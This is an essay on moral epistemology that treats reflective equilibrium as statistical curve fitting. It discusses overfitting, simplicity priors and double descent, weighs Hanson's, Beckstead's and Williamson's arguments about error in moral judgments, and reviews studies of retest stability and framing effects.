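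The researchers then kept the curves and moved the points so that the straight line, already the simplest option, also fitted slightly better than the rest. The choices still averaged 2.12. Another group rated how closely each curve fitted these points, and gave straight lines 51 out of 100 and cubics 54, although the cubics fitted slightly worse. Johnson and colleagues infer that people treat complexity as a sign of good fit. If this carries over to ethics, which these experiments did not test, an elaborate theory may seem to match our judgments better than it does.

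### What has to be true for it to work

AIC, BIC and their relatives can be expected to favor models that predict well when these conditions hold:

- The random errors are independent. If errors come in clumps, eight judgments contain less information than the formulas assume, and the penalty for complexity is too small. The invented data break this condition, because the second wording gets the higher answer in every row. A later section takes up whether real moral judgments do any better.
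- New cases resemble the old ones. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes the standard assumption, which is that the same unknown process generates both. A good score on rescues of up to 1,000 people is no evidence about rescues of a million.
- At least one candidate comes close to the real pattern. The scores only compare the models on the list, so one of them will win even if all of them are badly wrong.
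- There are held-out cases to check against. Without them, one has to take the other conditions on trust.

The running example shows how much the last check depends on which cases we hold out. If we leave out one answer at a time and predict it with each model fitted to the other seven, the squared errors add up to 2.32 for A, 0.75 for B and 1.84 for C. These errors rank the models in the same order as the AIC scores.

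Holding out a whole wording, by fitting to each wording in turn and predicting the other, gives total errors of 2.32 for A, 1.71 for B and 1.84 for C, so B's lead over C nearly disappears. When only a single answer was held out, the fitted data still included other answers to the same wording, and the error they shared with the missing answer helped B predict it. A is even the most accurate of the three when fitted only to the first wording and used to predict the second, with a squared error of 0.30 against 0.87 for B and 0.92 for C.

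If both wordings lead people to undervalue large rescues, none of these tests will detect the error, just as held-out judgments from Kant's day would not have revealed the shared prejudice about marriage.

### No free lunch

Mathematicians have also proved that, averaged over all possible patterns, every prediction method does exactly as well as guessing on cases it has not seen. This is called the no-free-lunch result. If someone has answered three of five yes-or-no moral questions, the answers to the other two could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Whatever a method predicts, it gets half of the answers right on average over these four possibilities. The same is true for any number of questions, so a preference for complicated rules does as well on average as a preference for simple ones.

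Hardly anyone thinks all patterns are equally likely. If they were, the answered questions would tell us nothing about the others, and fitting anything would be pointless. But the result means that preferring simplicity requires a premise about which patterns are likely, and that premise has to come from outside the mathematics.

Sterkenburg thinks a qualified argument for simplicity survives. It applies to classes of rules and measures the complexity of a class by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of cases to which rules in the class can assign every possible combination of verdicts. Consider rules of the form "A rescue is obligatory if it would save at least t people". For any single rescue, some value of t makes it obligatory and another makes it optional. But with two rescues of different sizes, no value of t makes the smaller one obligatory and the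 larger one optional, so the VC dimension of this class is 1. Rules that give the verdict "yes" to a number x when sin(bx) is positive also have one adjustable number, b, but their VC dimension is infinite.

The lower a class's VC dimension, the fewer judgments one needs before the rule that fits them best is probably almost as good as the best rule in the class. This is a reason to start with a simple class, but the best rule in that class may still be terrible. For example, a class that contains only the rule "Every act is permissible" has a VC dimension of 0, and no number of judgments would lead to a better rule. Sterkenburg concludes that prior knowledge has to limit the preference for simplicity, since only prior knowledge can suggest which classes contain a good rule.

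### Very flexible models that predict well

Until recently, textbooks drew prediction error as a U-shaped curve. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls because the bias shrinks, then rises because the variance grows. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) credits Mikhail Belkin and colleagues with observing that the error may fall a second time if one keeps adding parameters after the model fits its training data perfectly, a pattern called double descent. According to later work by Belkin and others, cited in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), the curve can have any number of peaks.

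Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, illustrate double descent by fitting polynomials to noisy data from a cubic curve. A straight line underfits, and a polynomial of order 20 swings wildly between the points. A cubic predicts well, but so does a polynomial of order 1,000. With that many coefficients, countless curves pass through every point, and the usual fitting procedures produce a smooth one. There is still a preference for simplicity, but it now comes from the fitting procedure, and nobody deliberately built it in.

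Wilson recommends putting it there on purpose. His example is a polynomial of high order, fitted by minimizing

misfit + Σ γ^j · w_j²,

where w_j is the coefficient on x^j and γ is a number greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ costs 512 times as much as one of the same size on x. The fitted curve uses high powers only when the data strongly call for them. On three test problems, each with a range of sample sizes, a polynomial of order 15 with such a penalty predicted as well as or better than both an unpenalized one and a plain quadratic.

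One could treat candidate C the same way, keeping its four free values but adding a penalty for departures from a straight line. If the penalty counts as much as the two judgments in each row, the value for 10 lives is 0.77, halfway between the row's average of 0.80 and B's line at 0.74. If the row had 200 judgments, the value would stay very close to their average. A philosopher who doubts that morality is simple could accept this preference, because it rules nothing out and has less influence as evidence accumulates.

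Wilson also gives a formula for how far such a preference can be trusted. Score each verdict 0 if the principle matches it and 1 if it doesn't. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

error rate on new cases ≤ error rate on judged cases + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where P is the prior probability one gave the principle before seeing the judgments. The bound assumes independent cases. Take a principle that is 10 bits long, so that a typical simplicity prior gives it a probability of 1/1,024, and set δ to 0.05. With eight judgments the last term is 0.79, so even a perfect fit guarantees only that the principle will get no more than 79% of new cases wrong. With 1,000 judgments the term falls to 0.07.

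The bound holds for any prior, including one that favors long principles. If someone gave a rambling list of duties a prior probability of 1/1,024 and then found that it matched the judgments, they would have the same guarantee. The guarantee is stronger when the principle that fits had a higher prior probability, whatever the reason for assigning it. Favoring simple principles therefore helps only if the principles that fit tend to be simple.

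Dubova and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from scientific practice, that simplifying helps when it rests on reliable assumptions and hurts when it doesn't. There is little evidence that complex models predict reoffending or the outcomes of fragile families better than models with a few important variables. Yet simple models of brain activity can detect oscillations that aren't there. Simple models are also only one option for small and noisy data sets. Climate scientists, for example, combine the forecasts of dozens of models instead of choosing one. Dubova and colleagues note that it is still an open question how well very flexible models work in entirely new settings.

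When data are plentiful, they see promise in starting with a complex model and working toward a simpler one. Their example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Psychologists fitted a complex machine-learning model to roughly 40 million of these decisions, then used it to find what their simpler theories of moral judgment had left out.

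## Do errors in our judgments favour simpler principles?

Hanson, Beckstead and Williamson have each argued that errors in our judgments give us a reason to prefer simpler theories to ones that match the judgments more closely. Applied to values, the argument runs as follows:

1. Our case judgments contain a good deal of error.
2. The more error they contain, the less it counts against a principle that it contradicts some of them.
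3. When fit counts for less, other grounds for choosing a principle count for more, and simplicity is one of those grounds.

How much error our judgments contain is an empirical question for the next section. If they contain a lot, Bayes' rule implies that a mismatch between a principle and a judgment counts less against the principle. The appeal to simplicity is the weak point, because larger errors give more influence to whatever someone believed before consulting the judgments, and those beliefs need not favour simple principles.

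### Larger errors and simpler curves

Hanson, in *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), treats reflective equilibrium as a kind of Bayesian curve fitting. Each candidate is a curve plus a description of how judgments scatter around it. Hanson argues that the larger the errors we expect, the more we will tend to prefer the simpler of two curves. Large errors scatter neighboring points, which makes it hard to tell a real bend in the curve from an error.

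The invented example about saving N lives shows this effect. Suppose we know the size s of a typical random error. AIC then takes the form

score = RSS/s² + 2k,

and lower scores are still better. Candidate A (y = x) has a squared error (RSS) of 2.32, and candidate B (y = ax) has 0.469 and one adjustable number, so A scores better than B when

2.32/s² < 0.469/s² + 2,

which means that s² is above 0.926 and s is above 0.96. By the same calculation, candidate C, with its four separate values, scores better than B only when s is below about 0.04. As the assumed error grows, the best candidate changes from C to B and then from B to A, as Hanson would expect.

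A requires very large errors, though. Since y is a logarithm, an error of 0.96 is a factor of nine. If random errors were that large, two answers to the same question would typically differ by about 1.36 (0.96 times the square root of two), a factor of 23. The pairs in the example differ by at most 0.6, a factor of four. So random error poorly explains why the answers mostly fall below the line y = x. A shared error would explain it better, because it would lower both answers in a pair and leave the gap between them small.

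Hanson's essay is mostly about which judgments to distrust. He gives two signs that a confident intuition may be wrong: it arose from a historical accident, or it secretly serves its holder or the holder's group. An example of the second is some slaveholders' sincere belief that slaves needed protection from freedom. Hanson argues that our evolved intuitions about health care show both signs and deserve less weight than other intuitions. If he is right, a principle that makes health care a special case loses much of its support, and a more general principle can replace it.

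That would be a simplification, but it doesn't depend on any preference for simplicity. Discounting suspect judgments can also change a principle without simplifying it. In the example, ignoring the answers to the first wording gives a value of 0.864 for a, and ignoring the answers to the second gives 0.621. The two resulting formulas are equally simple, but the first makes saving 1,000 lives about 390 times as good as saving one, while the second makes it 73 times as good.

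### How much damage a counterexample does

Beckstead developed Hanson's comparison into advice for moral philosophers. On his account, one considers moral theories together with hypotheses about how judgments go wrong, and the judgments change the probabilities of both:

P(theory, error | judgments) ∝ P(theory, error) × P(judgments | theory, error).

The less accurate our judgments are, the more Beckstead would rely on background theories, hunches and general standards of reasoning, "perhaps including simplicity". If God dictated the judgments, we could reject any theory that contradicted even one of them. If they came from a device that shows "6" whatever it measures, we would have to rely entirely on prior beliefs. Real judgments fall somewhere between these extremes.

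One practical result is that a counterexample should do less damage than philosophers tend to think. Beckstead imagines an intuition of a kind that is right 60% of the time. It might seem that no theory contradicting this intuition could deserve more than 40% credence, but that ignores the rest of the evidence. Suppose the other evidence makes a theory 90% probable, and that the intuition is correct if the theory is false. Bayes' rule then reduces the theory's probability only to

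(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86.

Beckstead argues that intuitions about very similar cases probably share their errors, like repeated readings of a wrongly set compass. Critics can usually produce several counterexamples to a theory, such as five variations on the case of the doctor who kills one patient to save five. If the errors in those five intuitions were independent, the theory's probability would fall to 54%. If the intuitions are all right or all wrong together, they count as one, and the theory stays at 86%.

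This discount must apply in both directions. A utilitarian may cite a hundred cases in which people agree that it is better to save more lives. If those judgments share errors, they also provide much less support than a hundred independent ones would.

Beckstead makes an exception for counterexamples that are unlike anything a theory's supporters had considered and that concern matters on which people have firm opinions. For instance, average utilitarianism implies that one can improve a hell by adding people who suffer slightly less than those already there. He thinks this can be reason enough to reject the theory.

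He suggests that expecting more error might lead some people who already count simplicity in a theory's favor toward simpler theories. For example, someone torn between a long list of independent duties and rule consequentialism, which tells people to follow the rules with the best overall results, might move toward rule consequentialism. He notes that Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin are deeply skeptical of simplicity as a standard in moral philosophy, and his own arguments don't rely on it heavily.

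### Flexible theories hide bad data

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Williamson (2023) objects to the way many philosophers use thought experiments. They propose a universal theory, imagine a case where its verdict conflicts with their own, and treat the theory as refuted. If their verdict is mistaken, they may reject a true theory and never return to it. Williamson calls such a method "error-fragile", a term he borrows from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg.

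Fitting every verdict is risky even when the verdicts are quite reliable. Suppose a field has 50 standard thought experiments, and each verdict has an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so a theory that agrees with every verdict has about a 92% chance of being wrong somewhere.

Asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Williamson thinks people make the same mistakes because they share certain heuristics, quick ways of answering a question that usually work but sometimes fail. In *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) calls misleading cases "fool's counterexamples", by analogy with fool's gold.

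Philosophers who don't want to abandon a theory can repair it by adding a clause for each counterexample. Williamson objects that enough clauses will accommodate any data, including mistakes. The mistakes are then harder to detect, because no judgment conflicts with the theory.

Suppose the person in the running example misread "100 lives" as "10 lives" under both wordings, and so repeated the answers 0.6 and 1.0. Candidate C adjusts to fit the mistaken answers. Its squared error falls from 0.46 to 0.36, and it now implies that saving 100 lives is no better than saving ten. B's squared error more than doubles, from 0.47 to 1.03, and over half of it comes from the two misread answers, which would give someone using B a reason to check them.

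Williamson doesn't treat every added parameter as a mistake. Around 1960, Saul Kripke transformed the logic of "possibly" and "necessarily" by making the truth of a sentence relative to a possible world, which gave the theory an extra parameter. Williamson also accepts that counting parameters is only a rough guide to a theory's flexibility, and that in most of philosophy there is nothing definite to count.

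Williamson also doesn't allow philosophers to dismiss counterexamples just because they dislike them. Edmund Gettier challenged the theory that knowledge is justified true belief by describing people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck. The usual verdict is that these people don't have knowledge. According to Williamson, anyone who blames this verdict on a heuristic must say what the heuristic is, find independent evidence that people use it, and show how it leads to the verdict. They must also explain why the word "know" still refers to justified true belief even though people use it differently. He has seen no promising attempt to do this.

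A utilitarian who wants to dismiss the verdict about the doctor and the healthy patient must likewise do more than point out that moral intuitions are often wrong.

### Noise strengthens whatever prior one holds

To test whether errors favor simplicity as such, compare two exact rules for the value of saving N lives, y = x and y = 0.74x. If the random errors follow a bell curve of typical size s, the judgments in the example are e^(0.926/s²) times as probable under y = 0.74x as under y = x. (The number 0.926 is half the difference between the rules' squared errors.)

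Ann starts out thinking that y = x is four times as probable as y = 0.74x, because it is simpler. Ben starts out thinking that y = 0.74x is four times as probable, perhaps because he believes that most goods have diminishing value.

| Typical error s | Judgments favor y = 0.74x by | Ann's final odds | Ben's final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29,000 to 1 | 7,300 to 1 for y = 0.74x | 120,000 to 1 for y = 0.74x |
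| 0.5 | 41 to 1 | 10 to 1 for y = 0.74x | 160 to 1 for y = 0.74x |
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 for y = x | 10 to 1 for y = 0.74x |
| 2 | 1.3 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 for y = x | 5 to 1 for y = 0.74x |

As the errors grow, Ann and Ben both return to the odds they started with. Ann therefore adopts the simple rule, while Ben keeps the more complicated one however large the errors are. Hanson acknowledges more generally that people whose priors strongly favor certain principles, and who expect large and highly correlated errors, will end up with those principles. The same goes for people whose priors favor moral skepticism.

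Noise also gives little help to someone with no initial preference. Suppose candidates A and B start with equal credence, and a is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The judgments favor B until s reaches 1.1. Beyond that they favor A, but never by more than about 1.2 to 1. For very large errors the odds return to even, because such noisy judgments provide almost no evidence either way.

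AIC favored A at large values of s without using a prior, but it penalizes a rule only for numbers estimated from the noisy judgments. A rule whose numbers were fixed in advance avoids the penalty, whether or not it is simple. If someone had settled on y = 0.7x before seeing the judgments, that rule would score better than B whenever s was above 0.16, and better than A however large the errors were. A religious code with hundreds of fixed commandments also has no adjustable numbers. Noise is a reason not to keep adjusting a principle to suit each judgment, but a principle that nobody adjusts can still be long and complicated.

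### When the errors themselves are simple

When people share the same error, a preference for simplicity may not help us choose between principles. Suppose every life counts equally, but people's answers rise too slowly with the number of lives, so that they give a rescue about 1.5 on the logarithmic scale when it deserves 2. Candidate A combined with this error predicts the same judgments as candidate B without it. Each account needs one adjustable number, which sets how much people's answers lag in the first and how quickly the value of further lives declines in the second. Collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two accounts. In Beckstead's scheme, the choice between them depends on the priors, including the prior for the hypothesis about error.

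A's defender therefore has a simpler account of value without having simplified the account of the judgments. Williamson faces a similar objection to his work on language, which combines a simple theory of meaning with a psychological explanation of why people's judgments depart from it. He replies in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that the heuristics in this explanation add no extra complexity, because psychologists need them anyway to explain how people work out each other's mental states. A's defender could say something similar if there were independent evidence that people's answers lag in this way on non-moral questions.

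Shared errors can also make a simple principle fit better than it should. Williamson believes that people combine reasons as if putting weights on a scale, so they add them up even where adding gives the wrong result. For example, when someone belongs to two disadvantaged groups, the combined disadvantage may not be the sum of the separate ones. If he is right, a principle that adds reasons up will match people's judgments partly because it contains the same mistake.

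Powers's example of Kant on marriage supports simplicity only up to a point. Someone reluctant to add special clauses would have left out the one about husbands and wives. But the principle "Everyone should obey their natural superiors" is also simple, and it would have matched many common judgments about wives, servants and subjects without a special clause. Someone who valued simplicity and fitted a principle to those judgments might well have chosen it.

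### Choosing cases instead of simpler principles

Powers worries about overfitting, but she would use simplicity only as a tiebreaker between models that are equal in every other relevant respect. A more complicated model may explain more or cover a wider range of cases, and she sees no obvious way to weigh those advantages against its complexity. Hanson and Beckstead give simplicity a much stronger role, since they let a good enough prior outweigh a worse fit. Two moral theories are seldom equal in every other respect, so a tiebreaker will rarely decide between them.

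Her own remedy is to choose cases more selectively. She illustrates the problem with the literature on runaway trolleys. In one standard case, a bystander can divert a trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Philosophers have kept inventing variations and revising their principles to fit them. Powers counts 25 trolley cases in the index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm, many of which have variations of their own.

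Powers would give more weight to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of moral evaluation. "Harm one person to save many" generates both the diverted trolley and the man on the footbridge. It is less clear that this rule covers Kamm's Tractor Case. There, a tractor is also heading for the five, and the diverted trolley would hit someone, which would stop the tractor. A moral law, which has no exceptions, would have to give the right verdict here too. Powers thinks that a model, which is only meant to predict moral facts within some range, might reasonably ignore the case.

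This filter raises the problem of language again, because the simplicity of a rule for generating cases depends on the terms used to state it. It also doesn't help utilitarians with the transplant case, which is a plain example of harming one person to save many. Powers presents the filter as a recommendation with exceptions, and grants that some cases like the Tractor Case may be very important for other reasons.

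A statistician could test such a filter by fitting one model to all the cases and another to the selected ones, then seeing which better predicts held-out cases, but Powers doubts that ethics has enough cases to hold some out. Scientists also check for overfitting by seeing whether different models agree. She doesn't expect this to help much in ethics, because moral theories generally agree about easy cases such as breaking a promise and disagree about the cases that philosophers want to settle.

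Without held-out cases, ethicists can't use the statistician's test of whether preferring simplicity helped. Collecting new judgments solves this only if the aim is to predict judgments, because the new ones may share the errors of the old ones.

### Replies to Williamson

In a review of Timothy Williamson's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Greco (2025) calls Williamson "a paradigmatic bullet biter". Bullet biters follow a simple theory even when most people find its consequences incredible, such as Williamson's view that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else. In the blog post *Biting Bullets*, Greco defends the practice by arguing that a theory flexible enough to accommodate any judgment doesn't explain the judgments it accommodates.

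Greco's example is the standard model of belief, which represents a person's beliefs by the possibilities she hasn't ruled out. If she learns that a die landed on a prime number, the model predicts that she will rule out 4 and refuse bets on it. People sometimes make mistakes about which numbers are prime. Adding possibilities in which 4 is prime allows for this, but then the model no longer predicts what she will believe or how she will bet. In ethics, Greco contrasts utilitarians with particularists, who reject moral principles and judge each case separately. Particularists never have to accept a verdict that seems absurd to them, but they can't use principles to explain their verdicts.

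Greco also mentions the objection that current AI models have huge numbers of parameters and don't seem to overfit. He reports Williamson's reply that philosophers usually want understanding more than prediction. But Williamson's main evidence against overfitted theories is that they fail to predict new data. If prediction isn't what matters most in philosophy, he needs a separate argument that simpler theories give a better understanding of their subject.

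Readers raised several other objections in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025), a blog post about Greco's review. One concerns the word "data". In earlier work, Williamson held that a person's evidence is what that person knows, so a false verdict can't be evidence. He now treats verdicts as data, which may be false. One commenter doubts that the distinction between data and evidence is really useful in science or philosophy.

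Applied to ethics, the argument from error treats the verdict that the doctor may not kill the healthy patient as a measurement that might be wrong. But someone who knows that the verdict is true can reject any theory that implies otherwise, however simple it is. A defender can reply that the possibility of error in general doesn't show that we lack knowledge in this case.

Another commenter objects that when speakers consistently use a word in a certain way, a theory of its meaning should predict that use rather than dismiss it as a mistake. The commenter is less sure that this holds for metaphysics, where it is harder to replicate judgments with people who have no stake in a theory. A value principle meant to predict people's next verdicts should reproduce any stable pattern in them, but if it is meant to capture moral truth, everyone could agree on a verdict and still be wrong.

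The philosopher Kit Fine, whose theory of meaning Williamson says is overfitted, questions what counts as an adjustable parameter. He suggests that one extra element in his theory is a constant, like the speed of light, because the nature of reality fixes it. Williamson answers that theorists who don't know a constant's value can still vary it to suit their data. A moral realist could likewise call a in candidate B a constant of morality. But if the only way to find its value is to fit it to people's judgments, errors in those judgments will affect the estimate just as much.

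We can also suspend judgment instead of choosing between a simple theory and a complicated one. Another commenter on Leiter Reports compares a philosopher who finds a simple theory implausible and its rivals flawed to a geometer who doubts one of Euclid's postulates but has never heard of any other geometry. The geometer can reasonably suspend judgment about which geometry is true, and so can the philosopher about the theories. Someone who starts with equal credence in A and B and thinks the judgments extremely noisy is in a similar position, because their odds stay close to even. Treating the judgments as still noisier would only move the odds closer to even.

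## How unreliable are moral judgments, and are their errors shared?

When people answer the same moral question several times, they almost always give the same answer on clear cases, but on close ones roughly one answer in seven or eight differs from their usual one. Changing the wording or order of the cases can also shift a whole group's answers in the same direction. Researchers detect both effects by looking for inconsistency, so they miss any error that everyone makes every time.

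### Asking the same person again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient with a few features, such as the years of life the transplant would add and the time already spent waiting. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analyzed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in a second.

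They measured stability as the share of the time that a person chose the patient he or she chose more often. In the larger study, stability was at least 99% for three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for three controversial ones. In the smaller study, it was between 90% and 95% for the three harder pairs. (In their abstract, Boerstler and colleagues put instability on controversial pairs at 10–18%, somewhat more than these averages imply.)

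These percentages make people look more consistent than they are. If someone picks patient A 86% of the time and the errors are independent, their answers on two different days will conflict about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Stability also can't fall close to zero, because even someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would give their more common answer 59% of the time on average.

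People also change their minds about moral questions that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 8–20% of participants changed sides on whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral statements and found that responses to all of them were about equally stable.

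Random error explains why instability is concentrated in close calls. Suppose someone's sense of how much stronger A's claim is than B's varies from day to day around a fixed value, following a bell curve. If that value is 2.3 standard deviations from a tie, the person will pick the wrong side 1% of the time, and if it is 1.1 standard deviations away, 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how far apart that person considered the two patients. On the controversial pairs, stability rose with the gap (a correlation of 0.43). An instability rate therefore depends on the cases as much as on the people, and philosophers tend to argue about closely balanced cases.

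*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the largest and most recent of these studies. It used similar kidney questions, with eight features per patient, and analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Most of the 1,410 participants dropped out early or failed an attention check, so the general public's answers may well be less stable.

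Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise, because it is correlated with difficulty, with the number of features a person uses, and (more weakly) with longer thinking times. But random error would also be most visible in difficult cases, as the bell-curve example shows. Better evidence comes from fitting a separate model to each session's answers. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, although the correlation was only −0.12. If that reflects real drift, two answers given on the same day share some of their error, which slightly violates AIC's assumption that errors are independent.

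Such comparisons need care because a model fitted to only 60 answers is imprecise. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with an invented decision-maker who applied one fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to different sessions of its answers agreed on 89% of all possible pairs. Models fitted to different sessions of the same real participant agreed on 83%, and models of two different people agreed on 78%. So more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could be due to the fitting.

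Some of the change may not be error. In the 2025 study, about half of the participants gradually relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people either got tired and fell back on what mattered most to them, or worked out what they thought as they went along. Either way, a simpler model would fit the later sessions. We should trust that model to show what people would endorse on reflection only if the second explanation is right, and we can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right.

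### Order and wording

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of hypothetical cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced two comparison groups. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they then gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the effect. They questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They made half of each group wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

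The participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting a runaway boxcar, as in the standard trolley case, averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after a case of pushing or dropping a person into the boxcar's path. So people on average rated the same act slightly good or slightly bad depending on what they had just read. The effect size was d = 0.62, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. The average rating for pushing someone shifted only from 5.5 to 5.2 (d = 0.18).

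Wording had a larger effect. Participants read that a disaster would kill several hundred people and chose between a program that would certainly save some of them and one that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky program when the options were worded in terms of how many would die, and 32% chose it when the same options were worded in terms of how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

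Neither the delay nor familiarity with the problems reduced these effects, and they were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise or said they already had a stable opinion. Some of these subgroups were small, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that later studies confirmed the order effects.

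The choice between programs is a weaker example of moral error than it looks. In the disease version, 800 people are at risk, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Both options save 200 people on average. Someone who thinks they are equally good must still pick one, and makes no moral mistake by letting the wording break the tie. The boxcar ratings are harder to excuse this way, because participants could choose the middle of the scale both times.

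Judgments about general principles may be unreliable too. In their earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, on which killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The follow-up did not reproduce this effect, with 59% accepting the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other. But 22% of philosophers who had read about pushing someone said that harming a person face to face is morally better than doing it less personally, compared with 32% of those who had read about a trapdoor. If a person's prior includes convictions like these, it may contain some of the same errors as the case judgments.

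*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments on positive and negative wordings, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced the estimate to 0.22. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means that the average person in one group scores higher than 69% of the other group, and an effect of 0.22 means 59%. With no effect, it would be 50%.

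Framing effects have also held up better than priming effects, in which a barely noticeable cue is supposed to change someone's judgment. Many well-known priming experiments failed when other researchers repeated them, while the research on framing still looks solid (Knobe 2025, *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*).

### How many judgments does a frame change?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that whether they are this unreliable depends on how likely a frame is to determine a judgment. A frame determines a judgment when changing only the frame would have led the person to give an inconsistent one.

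Demaree-Cotton subtracts one group's percentage from the other's. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants rated a man's lie about a defect in the car he was selling when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. From this difference, Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that the order determined a given participant's judgment, and a 78% chance that it didn't.

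McDonald and colleagues object to this inference, and to her overall conclusion that about 80% of the judgments in such studies would stay the same. One problem is that people can change in opposite directions. Suppose 34% of people would say "worse" only in the first order and 12% would say it only in the second. The group percentages would still be 88 and 66, but the order would determine 46% of the judgments. So the order could determine anywhere from 22% to 46% of the judgments and produce the same group percentages.

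In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparing separate groups isn't enough, so they showed the same people more than one wording. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that an answer to one wording influences the answer to the next, as people's choices in the second disaster case were closer to an even split. Some people would also have changed their answers even if the wording had stayed the same. Researchers therefore need a control group that sees the same wording twice, to separate that random error from the effect of changing the wording.

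The philosopher Joshua May has argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and add that framing would be a problem even if those estimates were right. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that a frame can change how strong an intuition is without reversing it. Such a change matters a good deal for curve fitting if the principle has to capture how good an action is, but not if it only has to reproduce verdicts of "right" and "wrong".

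### Which errors average out

Whether an error is random or shared depends partly on how the judgments are collected. If every participant reads the version that mentions deaths, that wording pushes all their answers in the same direction. If half read about deaths and half about survivors, much of the effect becomes random variation between participants. The table shows which errors different kinds of repetition can remove.

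| Source of error | Same person, same question again | Many people, same question | Many people, varied wording and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse of attention or passing mood | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |
| One person's lasting quirk | remains | shrinks | shrinks |
| Effect of wording or order | remains | remains | partly cancels |
| Mistake that everyone makes | remains | remains | remains |

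Errors caused by lapses and moods are easy to remove by repeating the question. If someone gives a certain verdict 86% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers will match that verdict 98% of the time. Averaging the answers to two different wordings is less satisfactory, because the right answer might match one of them or lie outside the range between them.

Retest studies are meant to measure the errors in the first row. They set only an upper limit on accuracy. A person who gives one verdict 86% of the time can't be right more than 86% of the time on that question, but may be right far less often, because someone may repeat the same mistake at every session. For order and wording, experiments on philosophers give little support to some philosophers' hope that careful reflection by trained people will remove the mistakes in the lower rows.

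### When is a pattern an error?

It takes very little moral theory to show that two judgments conflict. If someone judges diverting the boxcar good under one description and bad under another, and the descriptions don't differ in anything morally relevant, at least one judgment is wrong, even if we don't know which. But we still have to decide what is relevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's suggestion that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". On that reading, the two wordings describe different prospects, so it may not be irrational to judge them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the same readings should have produced the same pattern when the case came second, and experts presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact. Similarly, reading about the push first might distort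 people's view of diverting the boxcar, or it might draw their attention to a real similarity between the two.

The most important candidates for shared error require stronger assumptions:

- Scope neglect is the tendency for valuations to rise too slowly, or hardly at all, with the number of people or animals affected. If people value saving 10 lives and 10,000 lives equally, nearly everyone will agree that something has gone wrong. But if they say that saving 10,000 is only 100 times as good as saving 10, it is an error only if further lives don't count for less. This is exactly the disagreement between candidates A and B.
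- Status quo bias is a preference for an arrangement because it already exists. One can test for it by telling half the participants that policy X is in force and the other half that policy Y is. If each group prefers the existing policy, the status quo has influenced them. Yet people make plans around existing policies, and upsetting those plans can be a real cost.
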